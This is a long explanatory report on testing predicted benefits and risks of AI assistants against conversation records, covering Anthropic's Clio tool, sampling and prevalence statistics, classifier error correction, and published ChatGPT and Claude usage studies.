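# Which predicted benefits and risks of AI assistants appear in real usage data

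## What was predicted, and what records exist to check it

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that answers typed or spoken requests in ordinary language or, in newer agent and coding versions, carries out the task. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, which are built for friendship, romance or role-play, are a separate kind of product, although some people use assistants for company too. Researchers began predicting how assistants would help and harm people before most of the public had tried one. Some expected faster work, tutoring and advice, while others expected cheaper fraud, lonelier users and more false beliefs.

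Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asked in *Clio* (2024), "Which anticipated benefits and risks are most borne out in concrete data?" They noted that remarkably little public data existed to answer this question. They introduced Clio, a tool that uses a model to summarise and group conversations so that staff can study them in bulk without reading them. Answering the question requires a list of predictions clear enough to be proved wrong, and records to check them against.

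### What a conversation record contains, and who holds it

Providers of AI assistants normally keep users' messages, the replies, their order and timing, and the account they came from. They can then compute simple facts, such as the language or the number of turns, and have a model add labels, such as the topic or task. They can also use data on account activity, such as how often a person comes back.

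The records consist of requests and replies, and they end when the user closes the window. They can show that someone asked for a cover letter or asked about a rash, but not whether that person sent the letter or saw a doctor. This matters for nearly every prediction below, because the predictions are mostly about what happens to people.

Providers hold almost all the records of how people use AI assistants, and Tamkin and colleagues give four reasons why so little is published. Users tell assistants personal and commercial secrets. Staff who read raw conversations would face repetitive and sometimes distressing work. Millions of messages arrive every day, far more than any team could read. Competitors could also learn about a company's customers from published usage data, so the company has a reason to withhold it even when publication would serve the public.

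A company's analysis of its own traffic can also leave out much of that traffic. The Clio results exclude business customers, both those on the Team and Enterprise plans and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, the interface developers use to build Claude into their own software. No company has a record of how people use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so a careful criminal has reason to prefer them.

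### The predictions

Most of the list comes from three documents, written mostly by researchers at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind). Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021) sorted 21 risks into six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. They did the work between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues (2022) revised the list for a conference in *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models*. Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) focused on assistants in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, defining them as agents that plan and carry out sequences of actions on a user's behalf. By then ChatGPT had been public for over a year, but hardly anyone outside the companies knew how people used it.

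The predicted benefits are these:

1. Productivity at work: assistants help people do their jobs faster or better.
2. Tutoring: people learn from assistants.
3. Access to health and legal information: people get usable answers to medical and legal questions.
4. Emotional support: people find comfort or guidance in talking to an assistant.

The predicted risks are these:

5. Misuse: people use assistants for fraud, influence campaigns, cyberattacks and weapons.
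6. Emotional dependence: users become attached to an assistant at the expense of their well-being or their other relationships.
7. False or distorted beliefs: users come away believing things that are untrue, or more sure of an unfounded opinion than before.
8. Loss of judgement and skill: users hand over decisions and tasks, and get worse at them.
9. Disclosure of private data: users tell an assistant things they would otherwise have kept to themselves.

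The predicted benefits come mainly from Gabriel and colleagues' 2024 document, because Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left benefits out of their 2021 report. Gabriel and colleagues describe efforts to build tutors, research assistants, relationship counsellors and companions, and they expect emotional support to be a real benefit "within appropriate bounds". They also warn of more loneliness and heightened dependence on technology. The predictions of emotional support and emotional dependence therefore come from the same source and concern much the same behaviour.

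Some entries match their sources less closely. The benefit of access to health and legal information is inferred from a risk. In 2022 Weidinger and colleagues worried that models would give wrong drug dosages or false advice on which drugs or weapons a person may own, which assumes that people ask models such questions. On judgement and skill, the documents describe undue confidence in a human-like system and tasks that people outsource to it, and loss of skill is a further inference. The entry on disclosure covers only secrets that users volunteer. The best-documented privacy failure in 2022 was a different problem, in which GPT-2 reproduced phone numbers and email addresses from its training text.

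The 2022 paper labels each risk "observed" or "anticipated". An observed risk is one that researchers have already found evidence of in language models. An anticipated risk has not yet been observed but seems likely enough to deserve attention. Disinformation counts as observed, on evidence that includes human raters who could not tell machine-written fake news from human-written fake news, and a student who made headlines by writing fake news with the model GPT-3. Bad medical advice also counts as observed, because medical practitioners asked a GPT-3 chatbot whether a fictitious patient should commit suicide and it answered yes. "Observed" therefore means roughly that someone has got a model to produce the harmful output, which does not show that the harm occurs in ordinary use.

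The 2022 list still classed fraud and scams, help with malicious code, overreliance, the disclosure of secrets and manipulation as "anticipated" rather than observed. Most of the risks that usage data might now confirm or undercut were therefore extrapolations from other technologies. The authors expected that more of them would later be classed as observed. They also excluded any risk that depends on a specific application, such as chatbots for psychotherapy, which helps explain why emotional dependence is much less prominent in their list than in the one from 2024.

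*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database that pools risks from many earlier documents, started from the categories in the Weidinger taxonomy, partly because other researchers cited it often.

### Warnings, scores and forecasts

Almost all the predictions listed above are warnings or hopes that something may happen, which limits how far data can test them. For example, Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2022 that models may make email scams more effective, by producing personalised text at scale or by keeping up a conversation with the victim over several rounds. No amount of honest use can disprove this claim, because a single such scam would be enough to make it true.

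A score is more precise, but it measures what a technology could do. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) quotes a forecaster who relied on a 2023 score by Eloundou and colleagues, according to which around 80% of the US workforce could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected by language models. The figure has no date attached and doesn't measure how many of those workers will use the models. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed American workers and found that scores of this type explain only about half of the variation in who uses AI. The score may still be right about potential, but it is a poor substitute for a count of users.

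Only the dated numerical forecast includes a standard, set in advance, for judging it wrong. Murphy and colleagues run a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked the panel what share of US adults will report using AI for companionship at least once a day. A July 2025 poll had put the share at 6%. The median expert expected 10% at the end of 2027, 15% at the end of 2030 and 30% at the end of 2040. Forecasts for 2040 varied widely, with a quarter of the experts giving a figure below 16% and another quarter giving one above 40%.

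The organisers will settle the question with nationally representative polls. They will accept a poll from up to twelve months before each date, and will run their own survey of at least 1,000 adults if nobody else has. They will not use conversation records, which would be hard to use because they count conversations rather than people. For example, the background material the experts read gives both the 6% of adults and an Anthropic figure of just under 3% of Claude conversations with an emotional purpose. Nobody can convert one figure into the other without knowing how often each person talks to an assistant.

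Poll results also depend on wording. The rules accept a question about "companionship, emotional support, social interaction, or simulated relationships", while the 2025 poll let respondents decide what companionship meant. Two surveys from 2026 suggest how much the wording may matter. Shimabukuro (2026) reports that the Pew Research Center found 4% of Americans using chatbots for companionship and 10% using them for emotional support or advice. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put the share of adult internet users who are "companion users" at 27%, with a definition broad enough to include people who use a chatbot to amuse themselves. The estimates range from 4% to 27% even before daily use is considered, so whether a forecast of 10% proves correct could depend on the choice of pollster.

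The same panel forecast the share of US work hours in which people use generative AI: 4% in 2025, 8% in 2027 and 18% in 2030. A regular survey tracks this share, which rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026 by workers' own reports, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. At that pace it would reach a little over 8% by the end of 2027, close to the forecast, and 12 or 13% by the end of 2030, well below it. However, the experts saw a starting value of 2%, which the economists behind the survey later revised to about 4%. The 2025 forecast therefore looked like a doubling when the experts made it, but American workers had already reached that level.

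Other forecasts gave no usable result. On the forecasting site Metaculus, MaxR (2021) asked in *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI* how many customers the most popular romantic companion would have before 2025. The community's answer was 5.84 million, but the site closed the question as "Ambiguous" in February 2025. Murphy and colleagues also asked how many classroom hours American pupils would spend with AI tutors, but dropped the answers from their analysis because so many respondents had misunderstood the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* describes later rounds of the panel, which covered cybercrime, health and wealth. These are outcomes for whole societies and may tell us little about what people do with assistants, whichever way they turn out.

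### Why most predictions named no rate

In 2021 there were too few users to measure how often each harm occurred. The taxonomies were also written for a different purpose. Weidinger and colleagues wanted developers to foresee problems and prevent them. For that purpose, leaving out a real danger is a worse mistake than including a remote one, so a list should be complete. They said that effects on jobs and inequality are hard to forecast because they depend on so many commercial and social factors.

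Harm also varies with the setting. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) gives the example of false information, which may be serious when a user asks about politics and trivial when the user wants a short story. A single rate for "misinformation" would count both cases together. The paper concludes that taxonomies of harm are invaluable for mapping risks but too broad for assessing individual ones.

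When a prediction doesn't say how common a behaviour will be, readers can decide what counts as confirmation after seeing the result. Suppose an analysis finds a worrying behaviour in one of every thousand conversations, which on a service with 100 million conversations a week is 100,000 conversations. A reader who took the warning to mean that the behaviour would be common will call it refuted, while one who took it to mean only that the behaviour would occur will call it confirmed.

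Safeguards also make predicted risks harder to check. If a provider builds a safeguard in response to a warning, a low rate in its records may mean that the danger was never large or that the safeguard works, and the rate alone is not enough to determine which. Usage data can show whether a behaviour occurs, how common it is as a share of users, conversations or messages, and whether it is growing. Determining whether anyone ends up better or worse off usually requires evidence from outside the conversation.

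### The kinds of evidence

| Kind of evidence | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company analyses of their own traffic | What very large numbers of people ask for, and how that changes | Life after the conversation; other companies' users; often business customers |
| Enforcement records and threat reports | Accounts that a provider caught and banned, and their methods | Misuse that nobody detected; open-weight models |
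| Public and donated conversations | Full text that any researcher can reread and relabel | People who would not share their conversations |
| Outside studies of company data | Real traffic, with questions that the company did not choose alone | Whatever the company does not release |
| Experiments and surveys | Effects on people (experiments); shares of a whole population (surveys) | Slow effects, in short experiments; behaviour that people misremember or hide, in surveys |

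These sources can disagree even about basic facts. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's traffic with two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding was popular in all three, but WildChat had many requests for image-generation prompts, and LMSYS had more people testing what a model can and will do. Each collection therefore gives a somewhat wrong picture of the average user, in a different way. Logs and surveys also differ. Bick and colleagues found that measures built from chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that span many occupations. A log may show that someone wanted help with writing but not whether that person was a nurse or a lawyer, which researchers can find out by surveying workers.

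## How a prediction is tested against conversation records

To test a prediction about dependence or lost judgement, a researcher has to decide what the behaviour would look like in typed messages, what to count, which conversations to sample and how to label them. The researcher also has to work out how often the labels are wrong, because when the behaviour is rare, conversations wrongly labelled as showing it can easily outnumber the real cases.

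### Turning a prediction into observable signs

*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that social scientists use to measure ideas people disagree about, such as democracy or ideology, for use with generative AI. The researcher starts with a loose concept, narrows it to an explicit definition, lists the observable signs, and only then builds a tool to count them. In the paper's example, the concept is text that demeans a social group. The signs include phrases that equate the group with an animal or a disease, and the measurement is the total number of such phrases.

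The definition is kept separate from the tool so that people who know nothing about classifiers can argue about it. Otherwise it ends up in a prompt, where only engineers are likely to read it.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines emotional reliance as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of real-world relationships, well-being or obligations. Conversation logs show the attachment much better than the harm. A user may well write that the assistant is better company than any friend, but neglected friends and missed work appear only if the user mentions them. Hours of use would be easier to count but would be a poor measure of emotional reliance, because a programmer who works with an assistant all day would probably score higher than most lonely people.

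Even with a careful definition of dependence, researchers have no agreed list of dependent users to check their results against. Wallach and colleagues therefore recommend several indirect checks on whether a measurement is valid. One is to see whether it agrees with a different measurement of the same thing. Here, researchers could give a questionnaire to users with and without the signs of dependence.

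### Users, conversations or messages

Suppose 100 people each hold four conversations with an assistant in a week and send five messages in each conversation. One person writes two messages that fit the definition, both in the same conversation. The prevalence can then be correctly reported as 1% of users (1 in 100), 0.25% of conversations (1 in 400) or 0.1% of messages (2 in 2,000).

Suppose this person holds 44 conversations in the week instead of four, and all 44 fit. The share of users is still 1%, but the share of conversations is now 10% (44 of 440). A headline writer could use either figure.

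The share of users who show a sign can differ from the share of messages that contain it. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared among 0.07% of weekly users but in only 0.01% of messages. Predictions about people, such as dependence or loss of skill, should be tested against the share of users. The period should also be stated, because someone who shows a sign once a year counts in the yearly figure but in only one of the 52 weekly ones.

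Most of Clio's published figures are shares of conversations, which depend on how Anthropic drew the sample. For their ranking of Claude's most common uses, Tamkin and colleagues drew a million conversations at random, so long and short conversations were equally likely to be chosen. For their comparison of languages, they drew Claude's replies at random and kept the conversations that contained them, so a conversation with twenty replies was up to twenty times as likely to be chosen as a conversation with one. If people who want emotional support talk for longer than people who want a recipe, emotional support will make up a larger share of a sample drawn by reply than of one drawn by conversation, even when the traffic is the same.

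### Drawing the sample

If the true rate is 0.07%, a random sample of 10,000 conversations contains about seven real cases, too few to say much about. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing site Pinterest deals with this problem. An existing safety model gives each item a risk score, and items with higher scores are more likely to be sampled. To keep the estimate unbiased, the analysts weight each sampled item by the inverse of its chance of selection, so an item with ten times the usual chance counts a tenth as much. In three policy areas, the share of violations in these samples was 6 to 11 times the share in samples drawn without the scores.

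An estimate will be wrong if it leaves out the weights or ignores earlier filtering of the data. Clio, for example, has an optional screening step in which a model answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation, such as whether it relates to US politics. Any percentage computed after that filter is a share of political conversations, but readers can easily mistake it for a share of all traffic.

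### How Clio groups conversations

Clio, which Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights, works in six steps:

1. It collects facts about each conversation, or "facets". A program counts the turns, while a model answers questions such as what the user wants, in at most two sentences and without names.
2. A second model turns each short answer into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers. Answers with similar meanings get similar numbers.
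3. A standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the embeddings into a number of clusters that the analyst has chosen. It places a centre for each cluster, assigns every conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members, and repeats this until little changes.
4. A model reads 50 summaries from inside the cluster and 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a name and a description.
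5. The model groups the clusters under broader headings, and those under broader ones still.
6. Clio drops any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes any whose description contains private information.

Clio groups conversations into named categories at several levels, and the top-level names can be too broad to show what a user asked. Tamkin and colleagues give an example from WildChat, in which a user asked why a crew in the online game Roblox would want to play ranked matches while the top crews were online. Clio put this request under "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which describes it well, but the top-level category was "Create and analyze diverse media content and entertainment", from which nobody could guess the request. Running Clio on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices.

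To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio summarised and clustered them without the list of topics, and then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the conversations correctly, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy fell to 84% on another 19,488 conversations about concerning subjects, such as illegal drug manufacture. The researchers attributed the drop partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which also lowered the quality of the test conversations, and partly to overlapping categories.

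This is good evidence that Clio can sort common topics. It is much weaker evidence about rare behaviour, because the topics averaged nearly a thousand conversations each, and a model wrote all the conversations, probably more tidily than real users write.

Anthropic's staff also checked real conversations by hand. They reviewed 200 summaries, half from conversations that safety tools had flagged, and found that 96% were accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the model left out some of the requests and usually kept the more harmful ones. In a separate check of 5,904 cluster assignments, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in the cluster Clio had assigned.

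### Clusters for discovery, classifiers for counting

Clustering conversations can reveal things nobody thought to look for. For example, Clio found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam, even though no single conversation broke the rules.

A classifier can only choose from the categories it is given, so it may mislabel a problem that fits none of them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examines an assistant that takes food and drink orders, and a model that judged its test conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 220 conversations, the judging model wrote 114 notes about suspected faults in the cart or the order confirmation. It scored 113 of them as brand voice problems because it had no category for mishandled orders. Anyone who read only the scores would have concluded that the assistant had a problem with its tone.

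A fixed list of categories makes counting possible because the list stays the same from one run to the next. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (August 2026), written for outside researchers in a pilot project, recommends using classifiers to measure prevalence and clusters to see what each category contains. Its account of how the company's own tool can mislead is unusually frank.

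Cluster sizes do not directly measure how common a topic is. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, because the model words its summaries differently each time and topics rarely have clear boundaries. One topic may be split across several clusters, and Clio merges clusters that are too small to release, even when they concern different activities. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic.

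A question that assumes harm can lead Claude to report harm that didn't occur. If a researcher asks what the assistant did wrong in each conversation, Claude will name a fault even where there was none. Anthropic gives the made-up example of a question about each user's attitude to running. Claude might decide that someone who wants book recommendations dislikes running, because reading is a stationary activity. Researchers can address this by allowing the answer "nothing notable" or by first selecting the relevant conversations with a separate classifier.

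The cluster names also tend to overstate harm. In Clio's prompt, clusters that "clearly describe harmful behavior are slightly preferred", and Anthropic finds that Claude favors such clusters even without that instruction. Legal guidance can be labeled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without hedging can be labeled "overconfidence". This bias is sensible for detecting abuse, where a missed case is worse than a false alarm, but it makes the tool less reliable for measuring how common abuse is.

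The main limitation of the accuracy figures is that they come from tests on conversation topics. The 2024 validation didn't cover questions about a user's emotional state or the model's behaviour, so Anthropic asks researchers not to cite its results in support of clusters based on such questions. Several of the predictions depend on these judgements, including those about emotional support, dependence and distorted beliefs, so the 94% figure doesn't support them.

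Outside researchers can't easily find such mistakes because they never see the conversations. In the pilot, they first tried their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the answers with the text. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude's own traffic, which is less casual. A cluster named "express romantic attachment to the assistant" would show that Claude had classified a fair number of conversations that way, but not how many users were attached.

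### Checking a classifier against human labels

The researcher checks a classifier's accuracy by having people label some of the same conversations, then calculating its sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Specificity is the share of the other conversations that it correctly does not flag.

Overall agreement with human labels is a poor substitute for these figures. If 0.07% of conversations are real cases, a program that always answered "no" would agree with the human labels 99.93% of the time. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of signs of psychological risk in chatbot conversations, reports 92.4% agreement between a model and a single human annotator over 2,959 labels. Because positive cases are rare, the researchers didn't choose the responses at random, and they describe the figure as agreement on that sample, which may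 differ from accuracy on ordinary traffic. Agreement ranged from 83.1% to 98.9% across risk factors.

Human labels also contain errors. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a study of AI recommendations, the form people filled in showed the model's verdict, which pulls their answers towards it. Dobi and colleagues found that even the majority vote of three human reviewers differed measurably from a single review. At Pinterest, they have people relabel a random part of each day's sample to measure errors on current material.

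### Why raw counts exaggerate rare behaviour

Suppose that 0.07% of conversations really show some behaviour, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99.9%. These would be excellent figures for a judgement about someone's state of mind. In a million conversations it would produce the following:

| | Real cases | Everything else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 665 | 999 | 1,664 |
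| Not flagged | 35 | 998,301 | 998,336 |
| Total | 700 | 999,300 | 1,000,000 |

Only 40% of the flagged conversations are real cases, and the raw rate of 0.17% is well over twice the true rate. The classifier wrongly flags only one innocent conversation in a thousand, but there are so many innocent conversations that these errors outnumber all the real cases. In a footnote to its own estimates, OpenAI similarly notes that even a highly accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

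The kind of content that is wrongly flagged also matters. At Pinterest, it is mostly borderline and rarely harmless. Tamkin and colleagues, however, found that Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged requests for help with a CV and with the combat statistics of monsters in Dungeons & Dragons.

Researchers can correct the raw rate if they know the two error rates. The observed rate is the sensitivity times the true rate, plus the false flags from everything else. Solving for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to labels from language models:

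true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the formula gives (0.001664 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000664 / 0.949 ≈ 0.0007, which matches the true rate of 0.07%.

The correction recovers the true rate only because the example supplies the exact specificity. If the classifier's specificity were 99.8% but the researcher believed it was 99.9%, the corrected rate would be 0.18%, two and a half times the true rate. Measuring specificity that precisely takes a great many human labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that allows for errors in the calibration set as well as in the main sample. With a million conversations in the sample, and human labels for 200 real cases and 10,000 other conversations, their formula gives a 95% interval from zero to about 0.13%. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 10,000 conversations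 that are not real cases, so a researcher who can label more conversations should label more of that kind.

Most calibration sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, used 164 human-labelled pairs of comments and found a specificity of 96.8%. With that specificity, the formula gives a negative rate whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%, and the researchers set such results to zero. Almost every rare harm on the list would be set to zero in the same way. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable when its denominator is small. A sensitivity of 60% and a specificity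 of 50% give a denominator of 0.1, which multiplies any error in the numerator by ten.

Given these difficulties, it is reasonable to omit the correction when it makes little difference. Dobi and colleagues normally report the raw rate, and apply the correction once the rate of false flags reaches about a tenth of the rate they are measuring. In the example above, the rate of false flags is about 60% of the rate being measured.

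The same classifier gives raw rates that are too high when the true rate is below about 2% and too low when it is above that. If 20% of conversations were really requests for tutoring, the raw rate would be 19.1%. Uncorrected figures therefore tend to overstate how often rare harms occur and slightly understate how often common benefits do. They can also understate changes over time. If the true rate of the rare behaviour doubled from 0.07% to 0.14%, the raw rate would rise by only 40%, because the number of false flags would stay almost the same.

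### When the search finds nothing

Suppose a classifier reads 250,000 conversations and flags none of them. The true rate could still be above zero, since a sample can miss a rare behaviour by chance. Statisticians take the highest plausible rate to be the one at which a sample of that size would have only a 5% chance of containing no cases. That rate is about 3 divided by the sample size, or 1.2 per 100,000 here. On a service with 100 million conversations a week, there could be up to about 1,200 cases a week.

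This limit assumes that the classifier would have caught every case. If it catches half of them, the limit doubles to 2.4 per 100,000, and if it catches one in five, the limit is 6 per 100,000. If nobody has measured the classifier's sensitivity, researchers can't state a limit. The correction formula doesn't help either, because there is nothing to correct when the observed rate is zero.

An automatic check can miss defects it wasn't designed to detect, as happened with an ordering assistant that Zhang and colleagues studied. The check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, which statistically would put the failure rate below about 4%, but a human review of the same conversations confirmed 23 separate defects. The developers had built the check to fail a conversation only if the assistant crashed, gave no reply or broke a hard-coded rule, so running it on more conversations would not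 have revealed these defects.

An empty result from Clio is weak evidence that a behaviour is absent, because the tool drops small clusters by design. A few dozen people planning serious harm might never appear in its results. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is no use for finding a single example of extreme misuse. Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster sizes for its own safety investigations, but outsiders don't see those results.

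### Deciding beforehand what would count against the prediction

All these choices can let a researcher reach a preferred answer. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) measured this risk in studies where a language model labels texts and a researcher then tests a hypothesis on the labels. By choosing among the models and prompts in the study, a researcher could have found a false effect for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no effect existed, and could have hidden 98.1% of the real effects. A researcher who tries a few prompts and keeps the one with the most sensible-looking results may have chosen the conclusion without meaning to. Even the best models in the study led to a wrong conclusion about a third of the time, and careful prompting didn't remove the problem.

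Researchers can avoid tailoring a test to the data by choosing the definition, unit, sample, prompt and the result that would count against the prediction before they look at the data. For emotional reliance, a researcher might announce that the prediction fails if the upper end of the corrected 95% interval is below 1% of weekly users, succeeds if the lower end is above 1%, and otherwise remains open. The 1% threshold is arbitrary, and the people who issued the original warnings could fairly object that they never named it. But an arbitrary threshold announced in advance is much better than one chosen after seeing the result. The researcher should also state beforehand how they will interpret a low rate on a service with strong safeguards, because otherwise both sides will claim it as support.

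### What logs leave out, and what a usage report should disclose

Even a perfect classifier would be limited to what users type. It can label a request for a phishing email, but the label doesn't show whether the person asking is a criminal, a security trainer or a novelist. Tamkin and colleagues add that someone with bad intentions can split a task into innocent-looking requests to different models, so that no single company sees the whole task. Conversation records also leave out what users do afterwards.

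Companies sometimes ignore these gaps when they report on usage. Balayn, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework to Characterize Reporting on Generative AI Use*, reviewed 111 documents from six AI developers, including Microsoft, where most of the reviewers work. In one document, on students' use of Claude, Anthropic interpreted short, direct exchanges as a sign that the student wanted an answer as quickly as possible, although a person can stop after one question for many reasons. In another, Anthropic reported that startups were the main early adopters of its programming tool, Claude Code, but the data didn't include the size of users' employers. None of the documents tracked people who use several assistants for different purposes.

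Balayn and colleagues propose a framework for what a report on AI use could include: the question it asks (who uses which system, where, when, how, what for and why), the study design, and the systems, users and kinds of interaction sampled. The framework also separates what people actually do from what they could do now and what they might do later. This distinction matters for testing predictions because the documents they examined gave information about potential use more often than about actual use. To interpret a prevalence figure, readers would also need the unit, the period, the exact wording of the classifier's question, the classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of human labels used to estimate them.

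Only 11 of the 111 documents involved a large-scale analysis of logs. 34% reported no method at all, and another 18% described their method ambiguously. The documents also often don't define "user". For example, Balayn and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that 28% of employed US adults report using ChatGPT at work, which doesn't make clear whether someone who tried it once last year is counted.

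## Company data on everyday use: work, learning and information

Few AI companies publish large studies of their own logs, but OpenAI and Anthropic have released enough to show what people ask for day to day. Researchers can use these studies to check whether people use assistants for work, coursework and medical questions, as forecasters assumed.

### What people ask ChatGPT and Claude

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations held between May 2024 and June 2025. A model assigned each message one of 24 labels, such as "Translation" or "Tutoring or Teaching", using up to ten earlier messages as context. The researchers then grouped the labels into seven topics. They never read the messages, and they checked the classifiers against human labels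 on conversations from WildChat rather than from ChatGPT's own traffic.

Three topics accounted for about 77% of ChatGPT messages. By mid-2025, practical guidance (advice fitted to the user, such as a workout plan) made up 29%, while writing and information seeking each made up about 24%. In two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to change text they had supplied. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages.

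The share of messages about work fell from 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Work messages still grew from 213 million a day to 716 million, but non-work messages grew faster, from 238 million a day to 1.9 billion.

Claude's users do far more programming. In the first million Claude.ai conversations that Tamkin and colleagues clustered, web and mobile app development made up over 10%, while writing, research and education made up 6 to 10% each. Anthropic's recurring Economic Index report matches each conversation to the nearest job task in O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations. The January edition (Anthropic, 2026) covered a million Claude.ai conversations from one week in November 2025 and classed 46% as work, 19% as coursework and 35% as personal. About a third matched computing tasks, and the most common single task was fixing software errors, at 6%.

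The March edition (Anthropic, 2026) covers a week in February. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks' share of Claude.ai traffic fell from 24% to 19% between the two samples, so use became less concentrated.

| Study | Sample | Dates | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | 1.1 million ChatGPT messages, one per conversation | May 2024 to June 2025 | Business plans, under-18s, logged-out users, people who opted out of model training, deleted conversations, banned accounts |
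| Tamkin and colleagues | 1 million Claude.ai conversations | 2024 | Business customers |
| Anthropic, January edition | 1 million Claude.ai conversations and 1 million API records | 13 to 20 November 2025 | Team and Enterprise plans; in the country comparisons, conversations flagged as possible violations |

The June edition (Anthropic, 2026) samples conversations every day instead of during a single week. It covers ordinary chats and Cowork, an agent product, and labels what each conversation produced. Explanations were the most common output (17% of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Daily sampling also showed that a badly chosen week could give misleading results. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May.

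Programming makes up 4.2% of use on ChatGPT and about a third on Claude. The gap partly reflects a real difference in use and partly the studies' methods. Chatterji and colleagues think the two services attract different people, and they point out that Anthropic's first occupational study counted only conversations that might involve a job task. One study counts messages, while the other counts conversations. Some programming has also moved from chat to coding agents and the API, which the ChatGPT study doesn't cover.

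### What a share of traffic proves

Traffic shares show what people use an assistant for, but they don't measure whether it helps them. Tutoring could keep the same share of ChatGPT messages even if every explanation it gave students were subtly wrong, as long as the students didn't notice.

A category's share of messages can also fall while its use grows. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to around 5% between July 2024 and July 2025, but total messages grew more than fivefold, so the number of technical help messages roughly doubled.

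Repeat use is better evidence of value. Chatterji and colleagues grouped users by when they signed up and found that daily messages per user had grown in every group. The earliest users sent fewer messages during 2023, but by 2025 they were sending more than ever. The researchers also cite choice experiments by Collis and Brynjolfsson, who estimated that generative AI was worth at least $97 billion more to Americans in 2024 than they paid for it. Both findings show that users value the technology. They are weaker evidence that users are better off, because people also return to things that don't benefit them, such as slot machines.

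### How the exposure scores were built

The best-known prediction about work is a set of scores for how far language models could speed up each occupation. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took the 19,265 tasks in O*NET and asked of each whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality. They used three ratings:

- No exposure (E0): the model saves little time or makes the result worse.
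- Direct exposure (E1): ChatGPT, as it then was, could halve the time.
- Exposure with tools (E2): ChatGPT alone could not, but software built on top of a model could.

Their preferred score, beta, counts a directly exposed task as 1 and a task that needs tools as 0.5. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, with core tasks counting double.

The ratings came from the researchers, from annotators who had reviewed model outputs for OpenAI, and from GPT-4. The annotators knew the models well but mostly didn't know which occupations the activities belonged to. On direct exposure, people and GPT-4 agreed about 81% of the time. Each put about 15% of tasks in that category, and two raters who picked 15% at random would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the human and GPT-4 ratings was only 0.22 for direct exposure and 0.59 for beta. The ratings matched much better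 for whole occupations than for single tasks.

The well-known estimate that 80% of US workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected depends heavily on tools that hardly existed in early 2023. According to human ratings, only 3% of workers had more than half their tasks exposed to a language model alone, compared with up to 49% when further software was included.

Later work has made the scores look less reliable. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe a replication that gave the same rubric to three newer models and got average exposure scores that differed by a factor of 3.6. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) re-rated the tasks and moved 535 of them from direct exposure to no exposure, along with 3,149 that had been rated as exposed with tools. One of the 535 is a firefighter's task of assessing a fire and reporting to superiors by two-way radio.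 ChatGPT seems unlikely to halve the time this takes, and no Claude traffic matched the task.

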